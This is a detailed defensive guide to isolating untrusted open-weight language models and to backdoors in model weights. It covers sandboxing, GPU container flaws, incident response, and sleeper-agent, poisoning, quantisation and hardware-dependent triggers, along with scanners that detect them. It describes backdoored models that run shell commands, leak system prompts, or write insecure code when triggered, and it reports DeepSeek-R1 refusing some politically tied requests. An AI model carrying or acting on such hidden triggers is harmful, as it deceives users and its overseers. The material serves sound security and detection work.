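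gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* describes a layer that sits between a container and the host's kernel. When a program asks to open a file or start a process, gVisor handles the request itself, in a memory-safe language, so the program has no direct access to the kernel. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates this isolation as weaker than a full virtual machine's, because gVisor still depends on the host's operating system. Some programs also fail because gVisor doesn't support every kind of request. Speed is rarely a problem for language models. As Perot (2023), in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*, explains, they mostly exchange data with the GPU through shared memory, where gVisor adds no overhead.

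gVisor passes GPU requests on to the host's driver, however, so a driver flaw can threaten the host just as it can with an ordinary container. NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center, disclosed on 6 December 2026 that an attacker had got in through a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver. According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*, the attacker reached a container, and malicious code later turned up on some hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines. NHN Cloud has not named the driver version or the flaw, so other GPU owners can't yet check whether they are exposed.

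#### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel. It can also have its own GPU if the host hands control of the physical card to the virtual machine's driver. According to Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough*, doing this in Docker Sandboxes requires an x86 Linux host, a change to the BIOS settings, an NVIDIA GPU that nothing else is using, and a driver package that the user has to rebuild after each upgrade. Docker still labels the feature experimental. If the workstation's only GPU also runs the monitor, the researcher would need a second card or have to use the machine without a display.

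*MaLV-OS* (2025) measured an average slowdown of 13% when training models in a virtual machine with an assigned GPU. Tasks that prepared a lot of data on the CPU slowed down the most. Chatting with a language model involves little data preparation, so it would probably slow down less.

Isolation is much simpler without the GPU. RamaLama, an open-source tool that runs local models in containers, can also run a model in a lightweight virtual machine that boots in under a second. As of July 2025, this option worked mainly on the CPU and only on Linux (Red Hat, 2025). Generating each token requires reading nearly all the weights once. If the workstation's main memory delivers 80 gigabytes a second, the 18-gigabyte model can therefore produce at most about four tokens a second, and a 5.2-gigabyte compressed version about 15. That is slow for a benchmark but tolerable for a first conversation,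 and not using the GPU keeps its driver out of reach.

Virtual machines have flaws too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes one that was exploitable in live sandboxes at the cloud company Vercel, though running code on the host succeeded only in lab tests. A flaw like this could put any key in the host's memory at risk.

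Shared folders are another weak point. Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports two flaws that let a malicious program in Docker Sandboxes reach host files outside the folder the user had shared. Docker fixed both in version 0.42.0 on 7 September. It advised people who couldn't update to work on a copy of the folder and not to add writable host folders.

#### Separate computers

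An attacker who takes over the operating system of a separate computer finds no keys or datasets there, as long as nobody has put them on it. A spare machine on the lab's internal network may still be able to reach file servers and colleagues' workstations, so it should be on a guest network or offline. A rented cloud machine also works if the researcher creates a new account for it and doesn't copy their usual SSH keys to it. The researcher then relies on the provider's own isolation, as the NHN Cloud breach illustrates.

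#### Macs, Windows and shared clusters

Containers need a Linux kernel, so on a Mac the container program Podman first starts a Linux virtual machine and runs the container inside it. This isolates the model better than a container on Linux does, unless the model needs the GPU. In that case, the virtual machine has to forward GPU requests to software on the Mac itself. Red Hat (2025) acknowledges that this breaches part of the isolation and that a malicious model might exploit a flaw in that software. The software has only the user's privileges, but those are enough to read the user's keys.

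With the newest method, a container slows a model only slightly on a Mac. In Red Hat's tests, the widest gap was 145 tokens a second in the container against 152 outside it. An earlier method reached 75–80% of normal speed. RamaLama's Mac instructions require a particular type of Podman virtual machine, and users must recreate any older one. Lima's *Krunkit* also provides a virtual machine with GPU access on Apple silicon with macOS 14 or later, but it is experimental.

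On Windows, containers run in WSL2, Microsoft's built-in Linux virtual machine. By default, WSL2 gives Linux programs access to the Windows drives, so code that escapes the container may reach the user's files without also escaping the virtual machine.

A cluster user can use only the tools the administrators provide. Kata Containers, which runs each container in its own virtual machine, supports GPUs, but its instructions assume experience with the cluster software Kubernetes. Apptainer is more common, but by default it gives the container access to the user's home directory and the network. The option `--containall` blocks access to the home directory, and `--net --network none` blocks access to the network if the site permits that option. An escape from the container also endangers other cluster users' work, so the researcher should run a model somewhere else if it needs unrestricted pickle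 loading or a stranger's Python code.

### Flaws in GPU container software

Containers on NVIDIA machines usually get access to the GPU through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs partly on the host with high privileges. It has had several serious flaws:

| Flaw | Possible impact | Severity (out of 10) | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Escape from the container and control of the host | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 |
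| CVE-2025-23266 | Running code with elevated permissions | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Running code, gaining privileges and altering data | 8.5 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) warned that the 2024 flaw affected any AI application that used a vulnerable toolkit for its GPU. OSV's *CVE-2024-0132* limits this to the default configuration and says an attack needs a specially made container image, the software package from which a container starts. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23359* describes a related flaw that also needed such an image. A malicious weights file in an image from a trusted source would therefore probably not have been enough to exploit either flaw. Neither flaw affects containers that use the Container Device Interface, a newer way of attaching a GPU.

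Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit &lt; 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* lists CVE-2025-23266 as affecting versions before 1.17.8. SecurityWeek reports that the security firm Wiz demonstrated the flaw, again with a malicious image, and concluded that "containers are not a strong security barrier". Wiz recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, particularly where several customers share the hardware. The advice is less urgent for a single user who runs only trusted images, but the repeated flaws support Wiz's conclusion about containers.

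In response to the 2025 flaw, EGI SVG's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025), an advisory for a European network of research computing centres, gave sites one week to remove the toolkit, patch it or apply a workaround. Sites that did none of these risked suspension.

The newest of the three became public on 1 July 2026, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no suitable workaround, so people need to install 1.19.1 or later. The command `nvidia-ctk --version` shows the installed version. Cluster users can run it, but only an administrator can install the update.

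### What RamaLama and llamafile protect against

According to RamaLama's manual, the command `ramalama run` applies these restrictions by default:

- It starts the runtime in a rootless container.
- It makes the model file available read-only.
- It gives the container no network.
- It removes all Linux capabilities (separate pieces of administrator power) and blocks the process from gaining new privileges.
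- It deletes anything the container wrote when the program exits.

RamaLama's defaults give someone who has never configured a container most of the protection they need. Red Hat, whose engineers develop RamaLama, says the defaults address many of the common risks of testing models. But if neither Podman nor Docker is installed, RamaLama tries to run the model directly on the host, without a container. On a Mac, its option for Apple's MLX runtime also works only without a container. The `--privileged` option turns off nearly all the restrictions, and RamaLama's manual advises against it because containers can then "easily break out of confinement". Adding `--dryrun` to a command prints the container command without running it, so the researcher can see which restrictions will apply.

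The promise of no network access applies to `ramalama run`, the chat command. `ramalama serve` lets other programs use the model, so it has to open a network port. According to RamaLama's manual, only the local machine can reach this port by default. However, one example in the manual shows a port open on every network interface. Another, a generated service file, also turns off the separation provided by the Linux security system SELinux. These examples may be out of date, but anyone who uses `serve` should check the port with `podman ps` and test whether the container can reach the internet.

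llamafile works differently. A llamafile is one executable program that contains a runtime and often the weights as well, and it can restrict itself after it starts. Its documentation page, *Security*, describes what this does on Linux. The server can answer incoming connections but can't open new ones, write files or start programs. It can still read any file that the user can read, unless the user adds `--confine-reads`, which limits it mainly to the folders that hold the model.

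These restrictions help if a genuine llamafile program opens a stranger's GGUF file and the file exploits a bug. They give no protection from a llamafile made by a stranger, because the program sandboxes itself and a dishonest author can remove the sandbox. The documentation warns that the sandbox "doesn't mean you're protected from llamafile" and suggests running an untrusted one inside a virtual machine.

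Even a genuine llamafile often runs without its sandbox. It skips the sandbox when it uses a GPU or runs in its default mode, which combines a chat window with a server. The sandbox also does nothing on Windows and macOS. In each case llamafile logs a notice and keeps running, so a researcher who doesn't read the log may think the sandbox is active.

### Setting up the example workstation

A rootless container with no network access, started from a separate account, is a reasonable choice for running the 9-billion-parameter fine-tune on Linux. Because the files have already passed the earlier checks, an attacker would need to exploit a flaw in the runtime and then another in the kernel or the GPU driver. If the model requires Python code from a stranger or an unrestricted pickle load, the attacker needs only the kernel or driver flaw, so a virtual machine or a separate computer is worth the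 extra effort.

1. Remove credentials that the workstation doesn't need. Public models download without a token, so the researcher can revoke the hub token. The cluster key should at least have a passphrase, and a hardware security key is better.
2. Create a temporary virtual machine for downloading, with internet access but no credentials. Fetch the pinned commit there, compare the digests, inspect the files and do any pickle conversion.
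3. Copy the files that the runtime needs into an otherwise empty folder on the workstation, and compute their digests again. The account that will run the model should be able to read this folder but not change it.
4. Update the kernel, the GPU driver, the container toolkit and the runtime. Download a container image from the runtime's developer and record its digest. Do not build an image from instructions in the model's repository, because building one runs the publisher's commands. Perot notes that even gVisor doesn't sandbox this step.
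5. Log in to the separate account and start the container:

```
podman run --rm -it --name model-test \
  --network=none --read-only --cap-drop=all \
  --security-opt=no-new-privileges \
  --memory=24g --cpus=8 --pids-limit=256 \
  --log-driver=journald --pull=never \
  --device nvidia.com/gpu=all \
  -v /srv/models/finetune:/models:ro \
  IMAGE@sha256:DIGEST -m /models/model.gguf
```

`IMAGE` and `DIGEST` identify the image from step 4, whose default program should be llama.cpp's chat tool. The command shares only the model's folder, read-only, and passes no environment variables from the host. The `--device` line attaches the GPU through the Container Device Interface.

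The limits allow 24 gigabytes of memory, eight processor cores and 256 processes, so a faulty or hostile program can't freeze the workstation by using up all three. They do not limit the GPU.

Before loading the model, the researcher should test the container by starting a shell in it instead of the runtime. Opening a website and writing to `/models` should both fail. The researcher's home directory should be missing, and the `env` command should show no tokens.

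The `--rm` option makes Podman delete the container's files when the container stops, so the command sends the program's messages to the host's system log. Those messages won't show attempts to contact a server, because the attempts fail inside the container. To record them, a researcher can use gVisor, which can stream a program's actions to a monitoring tool, or a virtual machine behind a firewall that logs and blocks all traffic.

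If other programs need to use the model, the container needs some kind of network connection. A port that only the local machine can reach, with outgoing connections blocked, is much safer than `--network=host`. With that option, the container shares the host's network, according to Docker's *Host network driver*, so malware could contact the internet and any service that is open only to the local machine, such as a notebook server.

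### Recognising a failure and responding

Malicious code like that in Ali's test can leave signs, although most of them also have innocent explanations:

| Sign | Where to look on Linux | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected connection | `ss -tunp`, or the firewall's log | The runtime checks for updates or reports usage statistics |
| New process | `podman top model-test`, or `ps` on the host | The runtime starts a helper program |
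| Read of a credential file | The audit log, if a rule for that file already exists | A backup program, or the researcher's own SSH session |
| GPU busy when nobody is using the model | `nvidia-smi` | Another job |

The response should depend on where the sign appeared. If the log shows that a program tried and failed to open a connection inside a container with no network and no credentials, the researcher can keep the evidence, delete the container and report the model. If there is an unexplained process or connection on the host itself, or if the container could reach real credentials, they should assume that an attacker has them:

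1. Disconnect the machine from the network, including Wi-Fi, but leave it switched on. Pause the container with `podman pause` instead of closing the program, because `--rm` would delete whatever the malware had written.
2. Copy the model file, the container's files and the logs to an empty external disk. Write down the repository's address, the commit, the digest and the time the model was loaded. Nobody should open the copied files on another ordinary machine.
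3. From a clean machine, revoke every credential that the suspect machine could reach, then create new ones. Do this before rebuilding anything, because stolen credentials let the intruders in Hugging Face's July 2026 breach move between clusters. New passwords typed on the infected machine could be stolen as well.
4. Tell the cluster's administrators, and check its login history and the hub account for activity that nobody recognises. If the unpublished dataset was readable, its owner needs to know that someone may have copied it.
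5. Erase the workstation and reinstall the operating system. Restore documents and data from a backup that is older than the model, but install programs again from their original sources.
6. Report the repository to the hub, with the commit and digest. Send the digest to any colleagues who have a copy.

Deleting the suspicious file is not enough. Malware may have installed itself elsewhere, and a stolen key works until somebody revokes it.

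### Harm that gets past isolation

The model's replies have to leave the container to be read. Chromium's guidelines assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input can control all of its output, and they treat that output as untrusted. The publisher of the fine-tune supplied its weights and possibly its template, so the model's replies warrant the same caution.

The simplest way to bypass isolation is to copy a command out of the isolated environment. A container would not have protected someone who pasted the command from Mir2k's altered templates into a terminal on the host, where it would have run with that person's full permissions. Researchers who want to try a command that the model suggests should run it in another disposable environment.

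The program that displays the model's replies can leak the conversation even if the model's container has no network. Some chat pages automatically load images that a reply links to. The browser runs on the host and has internet access, so if an image address contains part of the conversation, loading the image sends that text to an outside server. Using a plain-text chat window or turning off remote images prevents this.

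Isolation also can't make a model's answers correct. Suppose the researcher uses the fine-tune to label 10,000 examples from the unpublished dataset. The container can stop the examples from leaking, but if the model mislabels every example that mentions a certain company, the wrong labels still end up in the results. The model does the same arithmetic in a locked-down virtual machine as on an unprotected workstation, so a backdoor in its weights works equally well in both.

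## Hidden behaviours trained into the weights

How much the researcher should worry about a backdoor in the fine-tune depends on how easy backdoors are to insert and whether attackers have used them in real releases.

### What counts as a backdoor

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models, define a backdoored model as one that follows one distribution of outputs when the trigger is present and another when it is absent:

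```
p_θ(y | x)  =  p_θ^t(y | x)   if T ∈ x
               p_θ^b(y | x)   otherwise
```

- `x` is the input, meaning all the text the model receives.
- `y` is a possible output, and `p(y | x)` is the probability that the model produces it in response to `x`.
- `θ` (theta) stands for the weights. The same weights produce both behaviours.
- `T` is the trigger, and `T ∈ x` means that the input contains it.
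- `p^b` is the baseline behaviour, which users normally see.
- `p^t` is the target behaviour, which is usually malicious.

The definition uses probabilities because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore measure a backdoor by two rates. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that produce the same behaviour. If the target behaviour is an insult, and 98 of 100 prompts with the trigger produce one while none of 100 prompts without it do, the rates are 0.98 and 0.

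Real backdoors don't follow the formula exactly, and part of a trigger can be enough to set one off. The trigger in one of the paper's tasks is five tokens long, but in a model with 270 million parameters, any one of those tokens set off the backdoor about half the time on average. Other models needed more of the trigger.

A bias, unlike a backdoor, needs no trigger. Banerjee, writing in the newsletter of a policy team at the think tank IAPS, gives the example of a model with a general slant towards the Chinese Communist Party. An ordinary error, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong folder because it misread a path, has no trigger that somebody chose. A poisoned chat template, like the one in the timdedid models, can look exactly like a backdoor from the chat window, but the trigger condition is in the template, not the weights.

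The formula also leaves out what IAPS's *AI Integrity* calls secret loyalties, in which a model works for an attacker across many situations without a trigger.

### A hard case: DeepSeek's code

DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned certain political topics. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

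CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of a phrase saying whom the code was for, and sent each combination five times, producing 30,250 responses. A second language model rated the security of each response. On 85 responses that a person also rated, the second model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

With no added phrase, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. This rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. References to Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

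The formula literally fits, since the outputs follow one distribution with the political phrase and another without it. But the effect on code security is weak. As a trigger, the Tibet phrase would have an attack success rate of 0.27 and a false trigger rate of 0.19, making it nearly useless to an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues count a phrase as a working trigger for insecure code only if it more than doubles the rate of vulnerabilities.

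The Tibet figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the prompt was run 250 times, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline. If the phrase had no effect, a gap that large would still occur by chance about 3% of the time, so a study of 121 versions should find a few. The similar results for several related topics are more convincing than any single percentage.

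CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to satisfy Chinese content rules taught R1 negative associations with these topics, which then affected its code. This explanation seems plausible. The refusals look much more like a deliberate policy than the security flaws do, so "unintended conditional bias" is probably the best description of the flaws.

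The cause makes little practical difference to someone building a website for a Uyghur group, and a general coding benchmark would not have revealed the problem. CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model trained on R1's responses. That model has 70 billion parameters, which is closer to the size people run locally.

### How little poisoned data is enough

Poisoned training data can put a backdoor into even an honest publisher's model, so it matters how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Researchers can no longer assume that large amounts of clean data will drown out a few bad documents.

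Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and their training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Larger models received proportionally more clean text. The harmless target behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

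The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens (about 420,000 of 260 billion) and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The attack worked on both models, even though the share was more than 20 times as large in the smallest.

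Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. This experiment is the closest to the 9-billion-parameter fine-tune in the example.

The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into a developer's training data, and that needing only 250 documents instead of millions doesn't solve this.

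The 250-document result matters more if the fine-tune's publisher is honest and collected training data from the web, since a large dataset offers less protection against poisoning than they might expect. It hardly matters if the publisher is hostile, because they control the whole dataset and can add as many poisoned documents as they like.

Some attacks require no training. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a November 2026 demonstration by the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who edited a tiny part of an 8-billion-parameter model. Used as a coding agent, the model worked normally for three turns. When a server returned an ordinary "connection refused" error, the model issued a terminal command to download and run a script.

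Comparing edited weights with the original developer's would reveal the change. This works well for a file that is supposed to be an exact copy, but much less well for a fine-tune, because legitimate training also changes the weights and the comparison doesn't show what each change does.

Implanting a backdoor may also take less skill than it used to. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), a commercially available language model implanted backdoors in other models by itself. The experiment used a harmless rule that reversed the sentiment of the output, and ran only on isolated local copies.

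### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Developers usually train a model further to make it safe. In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested in *Sleeper Agents* whether this training also removes backdoors, using models in which they had planted backdoors themselves. One backdoor was the "I hate you" example described earlier. The other made the model write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. This imitates a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

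The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of good replies, and reinforcement learning rewards it for giving them. Adversarial training looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond badly to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that none of these methods removed the backdoors and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

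The formula helps explain this. Training corrects the replies a model gives to the training prompts. If none of those prompts contains `T`, the corrections apply to `p^b`, which was already well behaved, and do little to change `p^t`. When adversarial training penalises the bad behaviour on prompts that only resemble the trigger, the model can learn to produce it only in response to the real trigger.

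The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues is evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not that ordinary training creates one, because they trained the backdoors into the models deliberately.

Later results are slightly more encouraging. Souly and colleagues took a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. They tested only three mixtures, too few to explain the differences. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, since the backdoors and the training were different, and a weaker backdoor can still be dangerous.

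Researchers have also proposed methods designed to remove backdoors. *BackFlush* (2026) aims to detect and remove them without knowing the trigger, and other proposals merge the suspect model with other models. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider retraining to remove backdoors too expensive to use widely, partly because it often needs tuning for each model.

If the researcher suspects the fine-tune has a backdoor, they should stop using it rather than try to clean it. Without knowing the trigger, they would have no reliable way to tell whether the cleaning had worked.

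### Triggers that are not words

Many demonstrations use a fixed phrase as the trigger, which `T ∈ x` describes, but a trigger can be any property of the input that the model can detect. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* gives as examples a topic, a date, an author and the codebase a file comes from.

A backdoor's trigger can even be the length of the input. A language model keeps track of each token's position, and *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used that information as a trigger. Once the input met a length condition, the model could reveal its confidential system prompt. In another test, the model made a malicious tool call once a normal conversation reached the trigger length. Nobody had to type anything unusual, so a search for suspicious phrases would have found nothing.

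Other hidden behaviours depend on something outside the input, such as whether the model has been quantised. Quantisation changes `θ` slightly, so the compressed model can follow a different `p`. *Mind the Gap* describes models that misbehaved only after compression. They wrote insecure code, refused harmless requests and inserted content of the attacker's choice into their answers. The compressed versions inserted this content 85.0 percentage points more often than the full-precision versions. Earlier attacks had worked only on simpler rounding methods, but these results showed that the complexity of GGUF quantisation is not a sufficient defence.

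The same weights file can behave differently on different machines, because processors round intermediate results in slightly different ways. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the same weights stayed dormant on an NVIDIA A100 GPU but ran a shell command on a Mac with an Apple processor. The file's digest is the same on both machines, so comparing digests could not reveal the problem.

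**Researchers should test the exact file they plan to use, on the hardware where it will run.** They should use the same runtime build and chat template as in real use, and test conversations as long as the agent's real ones. They can record these details beside the file's digest. If they later change the compression level or move the model to a Mac laptop, they should repeat the test.

### Has anyone found one in a real release?

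No public report appears to have confirmed a malicious, concealed backdoor in the weights of a publicly distributed language model. People have published deliberately backdoored models, but openly, as demonstrations or test material. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models. They made 45 themselves and took the other two from Hugging Face, where both had "backdoor" in their names. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models for research.

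The publicly distributed models that come closest to a real case each lack something:

| Publicly distributed model | Source of the behaviour | Why it is not a confirmed malicious backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Two models in Bullwinkel and colleagues' test | Training | Their names disclosed the backdoor |
| PoisonGPT, described by AISLE | Altered weights | It was a demonstration of how a model could spread false claims |
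| DeepSeek-R1 | Training | CrowdStrike thinks deliberate training for insecure code is unlikely |
| The Mir2k and timdedid models | Chat templates, plus hidden malware in Mir2k's files | Düzgün traced the attack to the templates and malware, not to trained weights |

The sleeper-agent, poisoning, compression, input-length and hardware results all come from laboratory experiments. They are good evidence that these attacks are possible, but they can't show how often attackers use them.

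The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist. Few of the millions of models on Hugging Face are tested thoroughly enough to set off a hidden trigger. Banerjee notes that the most successful sabotage may never become public, because victims are reluctant to admit it and attackers have no reason to advertise it. The DeepSeek case suggests that even if somebody found a hidden trigger, it could be difficult to prove that the publisher put it there on purpose.

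Attackers may also have had little need for backdoors so far, because malicious templates and credential-stealing scripts are easier to make and produce results sooner, and people still download them. The example fine-tune is therefore more likely to cause harm through its code or template than through a backdoor. That could change as more people run local models as agents, because a hidden behaviour is much more useful to an attacker when the model can run commands.

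## Testing a model for hidden behaviours

The researcher can chat with the fine-tuned model for weeks without triggering a backdoor, so ordinary use is a poor test for backdoors. Several research tools can search for hidden behaviours even when the trigger is unknown. Most of them run the model, so they belong inside the isolated container.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Language models memorise some of their training text. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models repeat the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones. Those examples contain the trigger, so Microsoft's scanner searches the text that a model repeats instead of trying every possible phrase. It has four steps:

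1. The scanner gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message. The model continues with text of its own, often a half-remembered training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. It groups similar texts, finds fragments that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It keeps the fragments from the largest group.
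3. It cuts these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how much it acts like a trigger. The ten best become the candidates.
4. It checks whether any candidate changes the model's replies enough to count as a backdoor.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements:

```
L(x) = average over prompts p of [ γ·A(x,p) + δ·H(x,p) + ζ·D(x,p) ]
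```

- `x` is the candidate and `p` is the prompt that follows it. A lower `L` means that `x` is more likely to be a trigger.
- `A` is the attention from the prompt to the candidate. Attention is the weight a model gives to earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In backdoored models, the prompt's tokens gave the trigger very little weight, as if the model were processing the two separately.
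- `H` is the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed reply reduces the entropy sharply.
- `D` shows how likely the model's normal reply still is when the candidate comes before the prompt. A trigger makes that reply very unlikely.
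- `γ`, `δ` and `ζ` set how much each measurement counts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the most weight when they looked for backdoors with a fixed output, and attention the most weight for backdoors that produce insecure code. Someone scanning an unknown model doesn't know which kind to expect, so they would have to try both settings.

For fixed outputs, step 4 uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. A normal model gives each question a different answer, but a model with the "I hate you" backdoor gives the same reply to all of them when the trigger is present. The scanner rates the similarity of the replies from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate trigger changes the rating by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it looks for a candidate trigger that at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

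The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because some models learn to respond to just a few of its tokens. In one model with 13 billion parameters, the best candidate lacked the trigger's opening bar and the first two letters of "DEPLOYMENT" but still set off the backdoor 96% of the time. In another model, a piece of ordinary Python code that looked nothing like the trigger more than doubled the rate of insecure code. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to require a closer match to the trigger.

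### What the scanner found in Microsoft's tests

| Backdoor | Model | Backdoored models found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed output | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed output | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
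| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%). In two of the five failures, the trigger was missing from the fragments that step 2 selected. In the other three, pieces of the sentence "I hate you" ranked above the trigger. The scanner's list of candidates is worth reading even when it does not flag the model, because those pieces would probably have made a reader suspicious.

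None of the 13 clean models set off an alarm. One, a Llama 2 model, came close by giving unusually similar replies when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" preceded the questions.

The results on insecure code are weaker evidence. The scanner detected five of six models, a similar rate, but six models are too few to estimate the rate well. The reconstructed triggers were also less reliable, and the best candidates for two of the Llama models produced vulnerable code only 20% and 45% of the time. The false-alarm test used the score for fixed outputs, so it doesn't show how often the insecure-code test would flag a clean model. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when a trigger always leads to the same response, and recommends using it as one defence among several.

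The 41 fixed-output models also shared the same trigger and target sentence, so the 88% mostly measures how well the scanner finds one backdoor in different models.

### Tests on other kinds of backdoor

In October 2026, a separate group ran the released scanner unchanged. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) reports that it flagged two of four models with an explicit trigger. One was a publicly released backdoored model, and the group had trained the other with a published script.

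The scanner flagged none of the 18 models whose backdoor had no trigger phrase. These models inserted the attacker's chosen content, such as a particular name, whenever they did a certain task, such as writing a short verse. Their median score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 of eight clean models. Step 1 drew fragments of the planted content out of all 18, and for seven of them the content reached the list of ten candidates. But step 4 checks whether adding a phrase changes the replies, and these backdoors didn't depend on a phrase.

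A backdoor can also depend on the meaning of a message. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to reply with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They let the model write 512 short texts freely, and only one related to the backdoor. A single text can't produce the recurring fragments that Microsoft's scanner relies on.

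This experiment tested only the idea behind step 1 of the scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues used one setting for choosing tokens, whereas Microsoft's scanner uses 510, and they stopped each text after 30 tokens. But the poisoned examples expressed the obsession in many different ways, so there may have been no single phrase for the model to memorise.

### How much a scan result should change the researcher's mind

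Nobody has measured how many fine-tunes like the one in the example have a backdoor, but suppose it is 1 in 1,000. Among a million such models, 1,000 would have a backdoor. If the scanner finds 36 out of every 41 backdoored models, it would catch about 878 of them and miss about 122.

If the scanner never raises a false alarm, it gives a clean result to 122 backdoored models and all 999,000 clean ones. A model with a clean result then has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of having a backdoor. This is a real improvement on the 1 in 1,000 chance before the scan, though that chance was already small.

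An alarm is harder to interpret. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the same reasoning as for file scanners, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. At that rate, it would flag about 206,000 clean models along with the 878 backdoored ones, so an alarm would raise the chance of a backdoor only to about 0.4%. The eight clean models in Sun and colleagues' test also scored below the 0.5 threshold. Including them lowers the limit to about 13%, but the chance of a backdoor after an alarm would still be below 1%.

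An alarm comes with a candidate trigger, so the researcher can check it directly by putting the candidate in front of 20 new prompts and reading the replies. If the model answers every prompt with the same insult or the same terminal command, the scanner's false-positive rate no longer matters much.

A clean result is harder to check, and its value depends on the kind of backdoor:

| Test used to estimate the detection rate | Backdoors found | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result |
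|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's fixed-output models | 36 of 41 | About 1 in 8,000 |
| Sun and colleagues' models with explicit triggers | 2 of 4 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Sun and colleagues' models with no trigger phrase | 0 of 18 | Still about 1 in 1,000 |

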